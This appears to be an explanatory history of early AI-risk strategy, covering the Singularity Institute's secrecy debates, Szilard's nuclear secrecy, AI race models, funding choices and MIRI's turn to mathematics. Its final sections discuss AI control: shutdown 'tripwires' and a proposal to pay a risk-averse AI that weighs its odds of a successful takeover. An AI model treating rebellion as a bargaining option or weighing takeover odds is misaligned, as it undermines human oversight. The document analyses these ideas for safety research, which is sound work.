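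In 2012 Muehlhauser wrote that the Singularity Institute should keep much of its technical agenda secret, for the same reasons one might hide the DNA of an artificial supervirus. But in *Proposal for “Open Problems in Friendly AI”* he also suggested publishing a document on the parts that seemed safe, so that other researchers could work on them. These parts included mathematical theories of learning, ways to infer what people value from how they decide, and economic models of self-improving machines. He estimated that the document would take two months of Yudkowsky's time, 150 hours of his own and $40,000 for other researchers.

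Some readers disliked the secrecy, and one later asked whether the institute could release material it had once withheld, to show that its policy had changed. Another made nearly the opposite complaint, arguing that working out how to give a machine a precise goal about the real world would be a step towards the disaster the institute feared. It would also be a step away from existing methods that, in this reader's view, were safe because they couldn't give a machine such a goal. The two complaints show how hard it is to tell safe research from dangerous research, and outsiders could not check the institute's judgement without seeing what it had withheld.

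Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Grace found the misread column in Armstrong and Sotala's study of predictions only because they had published their spreadsheet. No outsider checked the institute's unpublished probability model in this way. Few experts took the institute seriously, so it could hardly expect them to believe that its best work was too dangerous to show. Secrecy was easiest to justify for a specific result that would give dangerous projects a large advantage, but as far as outsiders knew, the institute had no such result.

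### Leo Szilard's secret

Grace studied the best-known attempt by scientists to keep a dangerous discovery secret. In the early 1930s, the physicist Leo Szilard realised that if a neutron striking an atom released more than one neutron, the reaction might sustain itself and release huge amounts of energy. He patented the idea in 1934 and asked the British government to keep the patent secret, warning of bombs thousands of times more powerful than ordinary ones.

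In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (Grace), the historian of nuclear secrecy gives a less heroic account of Szilard's secret patent than usual. In 1934 nobody had yet discovered fission, the splitting of an atom's nucleus. Szilard had a different process in mind and planned to start his search with the wrong elements. Wellerstein thinks the patent was meant to interest the British military, but didn't, and that other physicists at the time had good reason to consider Szilard something of a crank. This matters for anyone who takes him as a model, because he is famous for one of his ideas that turned out to be right, and people whose equally speculative ideas failed are not in the history books.

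Early in 1939, after the discovery of fission, Szilard urged Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission research secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the unlikely possibility of a bomb, while Szilard thought it meant assuming a bomb was possible and taking precautions.

According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, Szilard and his friends worked out a scheme that March. Physicists would still send their papers to journals to get credit for being first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange copies privately. Fermi reluctantly agreed to go along with the majority, and leading British physicists promised their support.

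The plan depended on Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris, which refused to join. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle, and he doubted that everyone would honour an unprecedented pact promoted, as far as he knew, by two refugees. Competitors who published first might take the credit and the money his group needed. He also thought that copies sent to so many laboratories would reach Germany anyway. An American press release had also wrongly suggested that the crucial discovery was already public. In April 1939 his group published an estimate that each fission releases three to four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). Scientists in Britain and Germany soon alerted their governments, and both began official research.

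Szilard had more success the following year, after war broke out in Europe. Fermi and a student found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it a suitable reactor moderator, the material that slows neutrons down. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish. Fermi lost his temper, but a senior colleague persuaded him to keep the result secret. German scientists later measured carbon's neutron absorption wrongly and gave up on carbon. They tried a rare form of hydrogen instead but never got enough of it. In June 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American journals to send papers on fission to a committee before printing them, a system the scientists ran without the government.

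MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises Grace's conclusions. Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project on average, but this may not have mattered much because the project fell far behind for other reasons. His letter to President Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed, led to a government committee but doesn't seem to have caused the later rush to build the bomb. Wellerstein gives more credit to the British scientists who convinced the Americans in 1941 that a bomb was feasible.

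The carbon result is the best evidence in favour of secrecy. It was a single number, only a few people knew it, and it would have helped a particular enemy avoid a specific mistake. The 1939 scheme, by contrast, tried to cover a whole field in several countries, and one laboratory was enough to defeat it. It also required scientists to give up credit in peacetime because of a danger that most of them thought remote, and Szilard suggested paying young physicists extra for papers they could not publish. Secrecy about AI in 2012 would have required nearly the same sacrifice.

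By the end of the war, some who had built the secret system feared where it would lead. Vannevar Bush, who had pushed the bomb project forward, told President Truman in September 1945 that the United States could not hide scientific knowledge from Russia without also hiding it from most American scientists. He preferred international control to a secret arms race, but relations with the Soviet Union soon made such control impossible.

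### Companies, superpowers and sabotage

In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the United States and China. The early researchers foresaw both the pressure to hurry and the argument that stopping would only help a rival. They were less accurate about who would lead. Private companies, not governments, build the most capable systems and spend far more on them than most people in 2011 imagined any company would.

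Those systems need vast data centres and specialised chips that few factories can make, so inspectors now have much more to look for than Shulman and Armstrong expected. This advantage may not last. If better algorithms cut the computing power needed to a third each year, in three years a data centre one twenty-seventh the size could train a system as capable as today's. A treaty that limited only the largest sites would gradually stop covering dangerous projects.

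The company race looks most like the version of the model in which all competitors know each other's capability, since developers publish test results and anyone can try their rivals' products. The leaders are also close together, which is the worst case in that version. With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.1, the winner's safety would be only 0.2. The real danger is probably lower, because companies release many systems, not one, and can lose customers or face new laws when something goes wrong. The model leaves out these corrections, which will help less if one system suddenly becomes powerful enough to end the race.

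In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence between states. If one state made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with cyberattacks and escalating, if necessary, to bombing data centres. This threat was meant to deter any state from trying. Unlike sanctions, which may come too late, sabotage would happen before the project succeeded. But the rivals would have to know how advanced the project was and agree on how much progress would justify an attack. They might fail to detect a hidden project, and an attack on an ordinary data centre could start the war that deterrence was supposed to prevent.

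Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) argues that traditional arms control suits general AI badly, and suggests alternatives such as an "AI cartel" to separate military uses from civilian ones. Those uses would be hard to separate if Shulman and Armstrong are right that the greatest military advantage comes from faster research, because the same AI could design both drugs and weapons.

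In June 2026 Ferguson saw little sign of an arms control agreement on AI. Even without one, the United States and China could tell each other about accidents with their systems and learn from each other's mistakes, which teams in the race model could not do. A promise to keep humans in charge of weapons would achieve less. It would not slow the race that Shulman and Armstrong described, since a country could keep a human in charge of every missile and still race to design better ones with AI.

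## Dividing money and people

In 2012 nearly every plan for reducing AI risk depended on the same few people. In *Building the AI Risk Research Community*, Muehlhauser counted about four researchers on the subject at the Singularity Institute and about four at FHI, but not all of them worked on it full-time. The three at the institute for whom he gave figures added up to about one and a half full-time jobs: 40% of Shulman's time, 25% of Muehlhauser's own and 90% of that of Kaj Sotala, who worked remotely. Any time Shulman spent on arms races left him less time to recruit help.

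### What the institute could buy

The Singularity Institute's 2011 plan named three core strategies: solving open problems in Friendly AI, gathering people and money, and running the organisation better. Its priorities for the next year were published research, outreach and fundraising, better management, and the Singularity Summit, an annual conference for about 1,000 people. These priorities covered most of what the institute did, so they ruled out very little.

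The plan explained how the activities supported one another. Published research would make the institute more credible, which would help it raise money and recruit. The Summit was starting to make a profit. LessWrong had more than 100,000 visitors a month, and the people it taught to reason more carefully had become an important source of donors and staff. The institute also believed that AI risk researchers needed this training, but it wanted a separate organisation to take over the teaching.

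The plan gave few prices. In mid-2012 Muehlhauser wrote *How to Purchase AI Risk Reduction*, a series of proposals that donors could pay for, some with estimated costs:

| Purchase | Staff time | Other costs |
|---|---|---|
| Scholarly wiki on AI risk | 1,920 hours | $414,000 |
| List of open problems in Friendly AI | 2 months of Yudkowsky's time, 150 hours of Muehlhauser's | $40,000 |
| SPARC, a summer programme for mathematically gifted teenagers | Not given | About $30,000 |
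| Grant to an academic for one paper | Not given | $20,000 |
| Survey of AI risk and proposed responses | 30 hours | $5,500 |
| Short primer on one topic | 80 hours | $5,000 |

The most expensive item was a wiki that would make research on AI risk easier to find and examine. According to *A Scholarly AI Risk Wiki*, most of this research existed only in the heads and private documents of people like Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Shulman and Armstrong. A wiki would let readers go straight to the step in the argument that they doubted. It would have a little over a hundred articles and cost $462,000 over two years, nearly half the institute's budget, with staff time at $25 an hour. This estimate may have been too low. Muehlhauser described the staff time as 80 hours a week for two years, but he budgeted for 1,920 hours, which is 80 hours a *month*. At 80 hours a week, staff would have cost about $208,000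 instead of $48,000.

Sotala pointed out that almost any use of money can sound attractive, and that the institute needed to know whether the wiki was the *most* useful way to spend it. Readers could not tell this from the series, which gave the cost of each project but not how much it would reduce the risk. Dai suggested writing up the unpublished ideas as posts or papers and improving LessWrong's existing wiki. By November the institute had greatly expanded that wiki, according to *AI risk-related improvements to the LW wiki*, and still described the work as preparation for the larger wiki.

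SPARC invested in young mathematicians, who Muehlhauser argued in *Reaching young math/compsci talent* were more open to radical ideas, less settled in their careers and better at inventing new mathematics than older ones. One of the institute's best ways of reaching them was a Harry Potter novel that Yudkowsky was publishing free online. One reader questioned the claim about age, citing a 1988 review which found that mathematicians' output peaks around 30 and later falls by more than three-quarters, but that the average quality of each contribution doesn't change. Another asked why the institute should compete with established mathematics camps when it could recruit their students a few years later.

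### Research now or growth first

In *So You Want to Save the World*, Muehlhauser asked how to make the most research progress in ten years. People could start the research immediately, or spend seven years raising money and improving people's reasoning, then hire more and better researchers for the last three.

Suppose there are ten people. If they start now, they will do 100 researcher-years of work. If they recruit for seven years and their number grows by 25% a year, there will be about 48 of them, who will do about 143 researcher-years in the remaining three. For a growth rate *g*, the total is

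30(1 + *g*)<sup>7</sup>,

which reaches 100 when *g* is just under 19%. At 10% growth it is only 58. Seven years is also longer than it should be. With 25% growth, the best plan is to recruit for about five and a half years and do research for four and a half, which gives about 154 researcher-years.

This calculation leaves out several risks. If AI arrives at the end of the seventh year, the people who started at once will have done 70 researcher-years and the recruiters none. The recruiters catch up only if AI takes almost nine years to arrive. In this example, a 38% chance of AI arriving at the seven-year mark would cancel the whole advantage of growing first. So would a 38% chance that the recruiting fails and the original ten are still on their own. Muehlhauser also mentioned the risk that the field grows without doing much useful work, as many academic disciplines have.

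Some work also has to happen in order. Suppose a theory of safe AI requires five discoveries, each of which takes a year and depends on the one before. Ten people who start now can finish in five years, but forty-eight people who have only three years cannot finish, even though they work far more hours in total.

Ord called this property serial depth in a 2014 Global Priorities Project essay on when work on existential risk is most valuable. Growth and self-improvement, such as learning new skills, are worth more if they come early, because all the later work benefits. Course setting, or deciding what a field should work on, is also worth more early, because a small effort is easier to redirect than a large one. But people understand a danger better as it gets closer, an effect Ord called nearsightedness, so much of the direct work done decades ahead may be misguided. He recommended putting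 more into course setting, self-improvement and growth over the following decade, and leaving more of the direct work on specific risks until later.

This advice was sensible for existential risks in general but looks late for AI. The decade ended in 2024, when companies were already selling general-purpose models to huge numbers of people. At 25% a year, the eight researchers of 2012 would have become about 180 by 2026, and the field has grown well beyond that. But much of the growth came after AI had become impressive, so it is unclear how much credit the early recruiters deserve.

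Some people thought even recruiting was premature. In a conversation published by GiveWell (2011), Tallinn said he would like to see research on "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut down an AI if it behaved abnormally. He admitted that such tools were hard to value when nobody knew how soon anyone would need them. Karnofsky replied that this was exactly his concern.

A reader made the objection more general in a LessWrong discussion about whether donations to the institute would pay for anything beyond building a movement. The reader argued that the first organisations to offer protection from a future danger tend to appear before such work can be effective, and that people later forget the ones that started too early. Another reader disagreed, arguing that the philosophical and mathematical problems don't depend on current technology and that it would have been better to start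 300 years ago. This is true of some problems, but only if people can recognise them. Before computers existed, it would have been very hard to state the problem of AI safety.

### Karnofsky's verdict

Karnofsky also doubted that the institute was the right organisation to do the work. Early on, he thought that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject, but that the institute was still not a strong opportunity for a donor (GiveWell 2010). He reached the same conclusion in a long critique in May 2012, where he added the objection about tool AI.

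After reviewing a draft, Muehlhauser wrote that the complaints were generally either correct, especially about the institute's past competence, or incorrect but not something the institute had clearly answered in writing. This was an unusual response for the head of a charity, and Karnofsky counted it heavily in the institute's favour because it made him think the problems were more likely to be fixed.

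The institute was already changing. It had recently acquired a comprehensive donor database, a team of remote contractors and an office where staff worked together. The 2011 plan had also promised audited accounts, job descriptions for all staff and five independent board members. These were improvements, but the institute had taken eleven years to get to them, which lends some support to Karnofsky's complaint.

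The two sides also disagreed about what to compare the institute with. Its defenders seemed to think it was enough to show that AI risk was overwhelmingly important and that no other group focused on it was better. Karnofsky wanted to compare the institute with impressive organisations of every kind, and to know how likely a donation was to help. His standard was better for donors, because the best organisation working on an important problem may still be unable to solve it, and a donor can wait for a better one.

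In the LessWrong discussion about movement-building, a reader argued that planning worthwhile work is partly a general ability, so the institute's poor record was also evidence about its research. Yudkowsky replied that he had never claimed to be good at managing people, and that choosing the right mathematical problems was an entirely different skill. He added that anyone who had read his writings and was not convinced he had that skill should probably fund rationality training instead. The institute's record was fairly weak evidence about its research, but donors had little other evidence while so much of that research was unpublished.

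### The turn to mathematics

In the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter*, Muehlhauser announced that the institute had spent twelve years largely on building a movement and had succeeded well enough. Singularity University, a separate organisation, had acquired the Singularity Summit, and the new Center for Applied Rationality had taken over the rationality training. The institute soon renamed itself MIRI and concentrated on mathematics.

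One of its main problems was how a machine could safely rewrite itself. Suppose an AI replaces its own program only if it can prove that the new program will pursue the same goals. The new program will also act on proofs, so the AI must also prove that whatever the new program proves is true. But Löb's theorem implies that a consistent formal system that includes arithmetic cannot prove this in general about its own proofs. An AI that requires proof may therefore be unable to approve a new program that reasons just as it does. At a workshop in November 2012, Christiano and others began developing a logic that used probabilities to get around a related obstacle.

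Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky defended the change of direction in a 2013 conversation with Karnofsky and two scientific advisers, Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt (MIRI, 2014). Yudkowsky supported the change because nobody else seemed likely to solve the problem. He had little hope that giving a set of results to a reckless project thirty years later would make its AI safe. He thought the developers would have to design for safety from the beginning.

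Muehlhauser had other reasons. Technical work attracted exceptionally able people more easily than strategy did, and he could then get them to think about strategy as well. Universities also took technical work more seriously. FHI and other groups were covering strategy, and he had written in 2012 that FHI probably had an advantage there. He also thought that people could answer some strategic questions only by trying to design an AI. For example, a machine with *almost* the right values might be worse than one that cared nothing for people, because it might keep them alive in terrible conditions. Somebody would have to work on the design to find out how easily designers could make this mistake.

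The visitors were not convinced. Steinhardt doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the job. He also thought that more technical research would let developers add safety later in the process, while building it in from the start would need less research but much more persuasion. Amodei asked about a vision system that Google might build within 10 or 20 years, using a neural network whose workings nobody understood. Yudkowsky was mostly happy to include such a network as a component, as long as it did not choose actions or modify the system. He was much gloomier about adding safety to a complete AI that somebody had built without it.

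Amodei's example turned out to resemble today's AI more closely than MIRI's mathematics did, except that nearly the whole system is now a network of this kind. Developers train the network first and then try to make it behave well, which is roughly what Steinhardt thought more research might allow and what Yudkowsky feared. Muehlhauser, MIRI's director, said in the same conversation that the fastest route to general AI was probably a "massive kluge" of machine learning and narrower programs. MIRI was therefore working on a kind of AI that he did not expect to come first. This made sense only if somebody could persuade the leading developers to switch to that kind, or if MIRI built the AI itself.

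Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser disagreed about whether MIRI should try to build a superhuman AI. MIRI's *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013) explains that they compromised on a mission statement under which MIRI would do so "as necessary". Muehlhauser hoped it would never be necessary.

The same article includes a short version of the case for MIRI's work, suggested by the philosopher Nick Beckstead. In this version, almost all that matters is humanity's long-term future, which depends on machine intelligence more than on anything else. Friendly AI research is the most promising way to make machine intelligence go well, so there is a very strong presumption in favour of doing it. Muehlhauser thought the claim that Friendly AI research was the most promising way was the most dubious and least explored step, and he listed strategy research first among the alternatives. MIRI's choice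 depended on that claim, and only more strategy research could have strengthened it.

### Was strategy research worth the people?

A simple example shows why strategy research could be valuable even if it usually failed. Ten researchers have ten years to work on two technical programmes. One programme is useless, but they don't know which. If they divide equally, 50 of their 100 researcher-years will be useful. If two of them instead spend the first two years trying to identify the useful programme, the other eight divide equally in the meantime. If the two succeed, everyone joins the useful programme and the total is 88 useful researcher-years. If they fail, the total is 48. The attempt is worthwhile if it has more than a 5% chance of success.

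This is a strong argument, but it assumes that the strategists can recognise a right answer and that everyone else will act on it. The early record on both assumptions was mixed. The 2011 workshop on brain emulation couldn't decide between conflicting considerations and fell back on one about timing. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser asked how valuable strategy was compared with direct work, but MIRI changed direction the next year without a published answer. People who are good at mathematics may also refuse when a strategist tells them to abandon a programme they enjoy.

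Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson later argued that the value of each kind of research depends on how mature the field is. On this view, a young field should do a lot of strategy research, because a mistake about direction will waste the work of everyone who joins later. MIRI may have moved away from strategy too early, but it could reasonably rely on FHI to continue that work, since a field of eight people did not need two groups doing the same thing.

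### The money of 2015 and what the bets produced

Much more money became available in 2015. After the conference in Puerto Rico, the entrepreneur Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research. That July the institute awarded about $7 million to 37 projects, with Open Philanthropy contributing about $1.2 million. The $7 million was roughly fourteen times the Singularity Institute's annual spending when Karnofsky first interviewed its staff.

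Most of the grants went to technical work at universities, but the largest, $1.5 million, was for a strategy research centre under Bostrom. The Future of Life Institute's survey of possible research drew on both MIRI's technical agenda and Muehlhauser's list of strategy projects. Economists could also apply, and Hanson (2015), in *Detailed Description of “AI as Software Broad Analysis”*, proposed a study whose budget appears to have been about $265,000.

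Karnofsky and his colleagues at GiveWell and Open Philanthropy had been talking to MIRI and its supporters since 2011. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 despite strong reservations about the research, and the following year it committed $30 million to OpenAI. Karnofsky was now willing to fund AI risk work on a large scale, but he still did not think most of the money was best spent on MIRI's mathematics.

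The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* finally gave new supporters problems to work on, and it helped make AI safety a research field. But the direct results of its mathematics were disappointing. Today's developers use little of the theory, and in 2024 MIRI itself began to focus mainly on warning governments and the public.

Strategy research probably did more than technical research to bring in money. Musk had publicly recommended *Superintelligence* a few months before his donation, and the book persuaded many people who would never have read technical papers, such as those on Löb's theorem. The recruiting programmes are harder to judge. One of SPARC's organisers later wrote that the programme was "actually working", but did so in an appeal for donations, *Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC) Fundraising*.

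Outreach may also have hastened the danger. *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, a recent debate, discusses an account in which a talk by Yudkowsky in 2000 introduced Shane Legg to the idea of general AI. Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010, after Yudkowsky had introduced him to an investor. One participant points out that this resulted from Yudkowsky's loud warnings about superintelligence, which he could have given without also trying to build a friendly one. The point is fair to the research programme, but it makes outreach look riskier than it did in the 2011 plan, where the main worry was funding it.

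### Paying an AI not to rebel

So few people worked on AI risk that some promising ideas got little attention. In 2011 Shulman and Salamon gave a talk on risk-averse preferences as a way to make AI safer. Fifteen years later, *Risk-Averse AIs* (Forethought, 2026) made a much fuller case for the idea.

Suppose an AI wants as many paperclips as possible and thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe. If it values every unit of resources equally, people would have to offer it more than half the universe to make cooperation the better choice. A risk-averse AI values each extra dollar less than the one before, so it might prefer a small, safe payment. The proposal is to train AI to behave roughly as if its utility were

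*u*(*w*) = 1 − *e*<sup>−*αw*</sup>,

where *w* is its wealth in dollars and *α* measures how strongly it avoids risk. Utility never exceeds 1, so even the whole universe is worth only slightly more to this AI than a modest fortune.

Let *p* be the chance the AI gives to a successful rebellion, and *q* the chance it gives to people paying as promised. If a failed rebellion or a broken promise leaves it with nothing, it will cooperate when the payment is more than

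(1/*α*) ln(*q*/(*q* − *p*)).

With *α* = 0.01, *p* = 50% and *q* = 51%, the payment is about $394, or about ten cents a day if spread over time at a discount rate of 10% a year. If the AI is 90% sure of being paid, $82 is enough. But no payment will work if the AI thinks rebellion is at least as likely to succeed as people are to keep their word. The method is therefore meant for AI that is dangerous but not sure of winning. People could pay such an AI to admit that its goals differ from theirs, or to help make its more powerful successors safe.

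An AI that is too risk-averse might steal ten dollars when it is almost certain to get away with it, rather than wait for a larger but less certain payment. With an *α* 10,000 times smaller, the necessary payment rises to about $3.9 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which might still be cheap for the work of a superintelligence.

A reader of *Risk-Averse AIs* objected that nobody knows how to choose a superintelligence's preferences, and that people who could make it risk-averse could presumably also stop it from wanting to fill the universe with paperclips. The best answer is that risk aversion may be much easier to train, because a program can check exactly whether an AI chose $40 for certain over a 50% chance of $100 but can't check as precisely whether the AI is kind.

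However, small bets may not reveal how an AI would treat large ones. The AI with the smaller *α* is indifferent between $1,000 for certain and a 50% chance of about $2,001, so in a test with sums this small it would look almost the same as an AI willing to gamble for the universe. In 2011, researchers had no general-purpose AI to try any of this on. Developers can now measure how their models respond to risk and try to change it, so leaving the idea until later did less harm than it would have for a problem with great serial depth.

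### How funders and researchers choose now

Open Philanthropy used the name "worldview investigations" for research on the beliefs that most affect how it divides its money. This research produced Cotra's forecast and Carlsmith's estimate of the danger. Even a rough date for transformative AI can be very useful, because a funder that expects it in 2035 should support different projects from one that expects it in 2080. *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century* proposes similar research within AI safety, where most researchers choose what to work on by intuition. It suggests comparing the main approaches in order to change where people and money go.

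In 2022 another funder, the Future Fund, offered prizes for analyses that changed its estimates about AI. It gave a 15% chance that losing control of AI would lead to an existential catastrophe if general AI arrived by 2070. Anyone whose published analysis moved this to 7% or 35% would win $500,000. There was a similar prize for moving its 20% chance of general AI by 2043 to 10% or 45%. These thresholds made it unusually clear when somebody had answered a question, but the prizes rewarded persuading the fund, whether or not the analysis was right. An analysis that became the standard reference on a question could also win $200,000, even if it didn't change the fund's estimate. The fund collapsed along with its backer, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, before it could award the prizes.

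Others try to choose projects that don't depend on one date. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that the evidence cannot settle when AI will transform the world, so people working on the problem should together maintain a mix of projects suited to early and late dates. He told Wiblin (2026) in July that general AI could easily be more than a decade away. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* points out that direct work on urgent problems also builds a community of researchers who can turn to other problems if AI comes later. Muehlhauser's choice between research and growth was therefore partly a false one, since good research helps a field grow.

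Forethought's 2026 list ranks projects by excitement, which is a cruder way to choose than the Future Fund's probabilities. But someone with a year to spare can tell from the list where to start, which wasn't possible with the 25 unranked questions from 2012.
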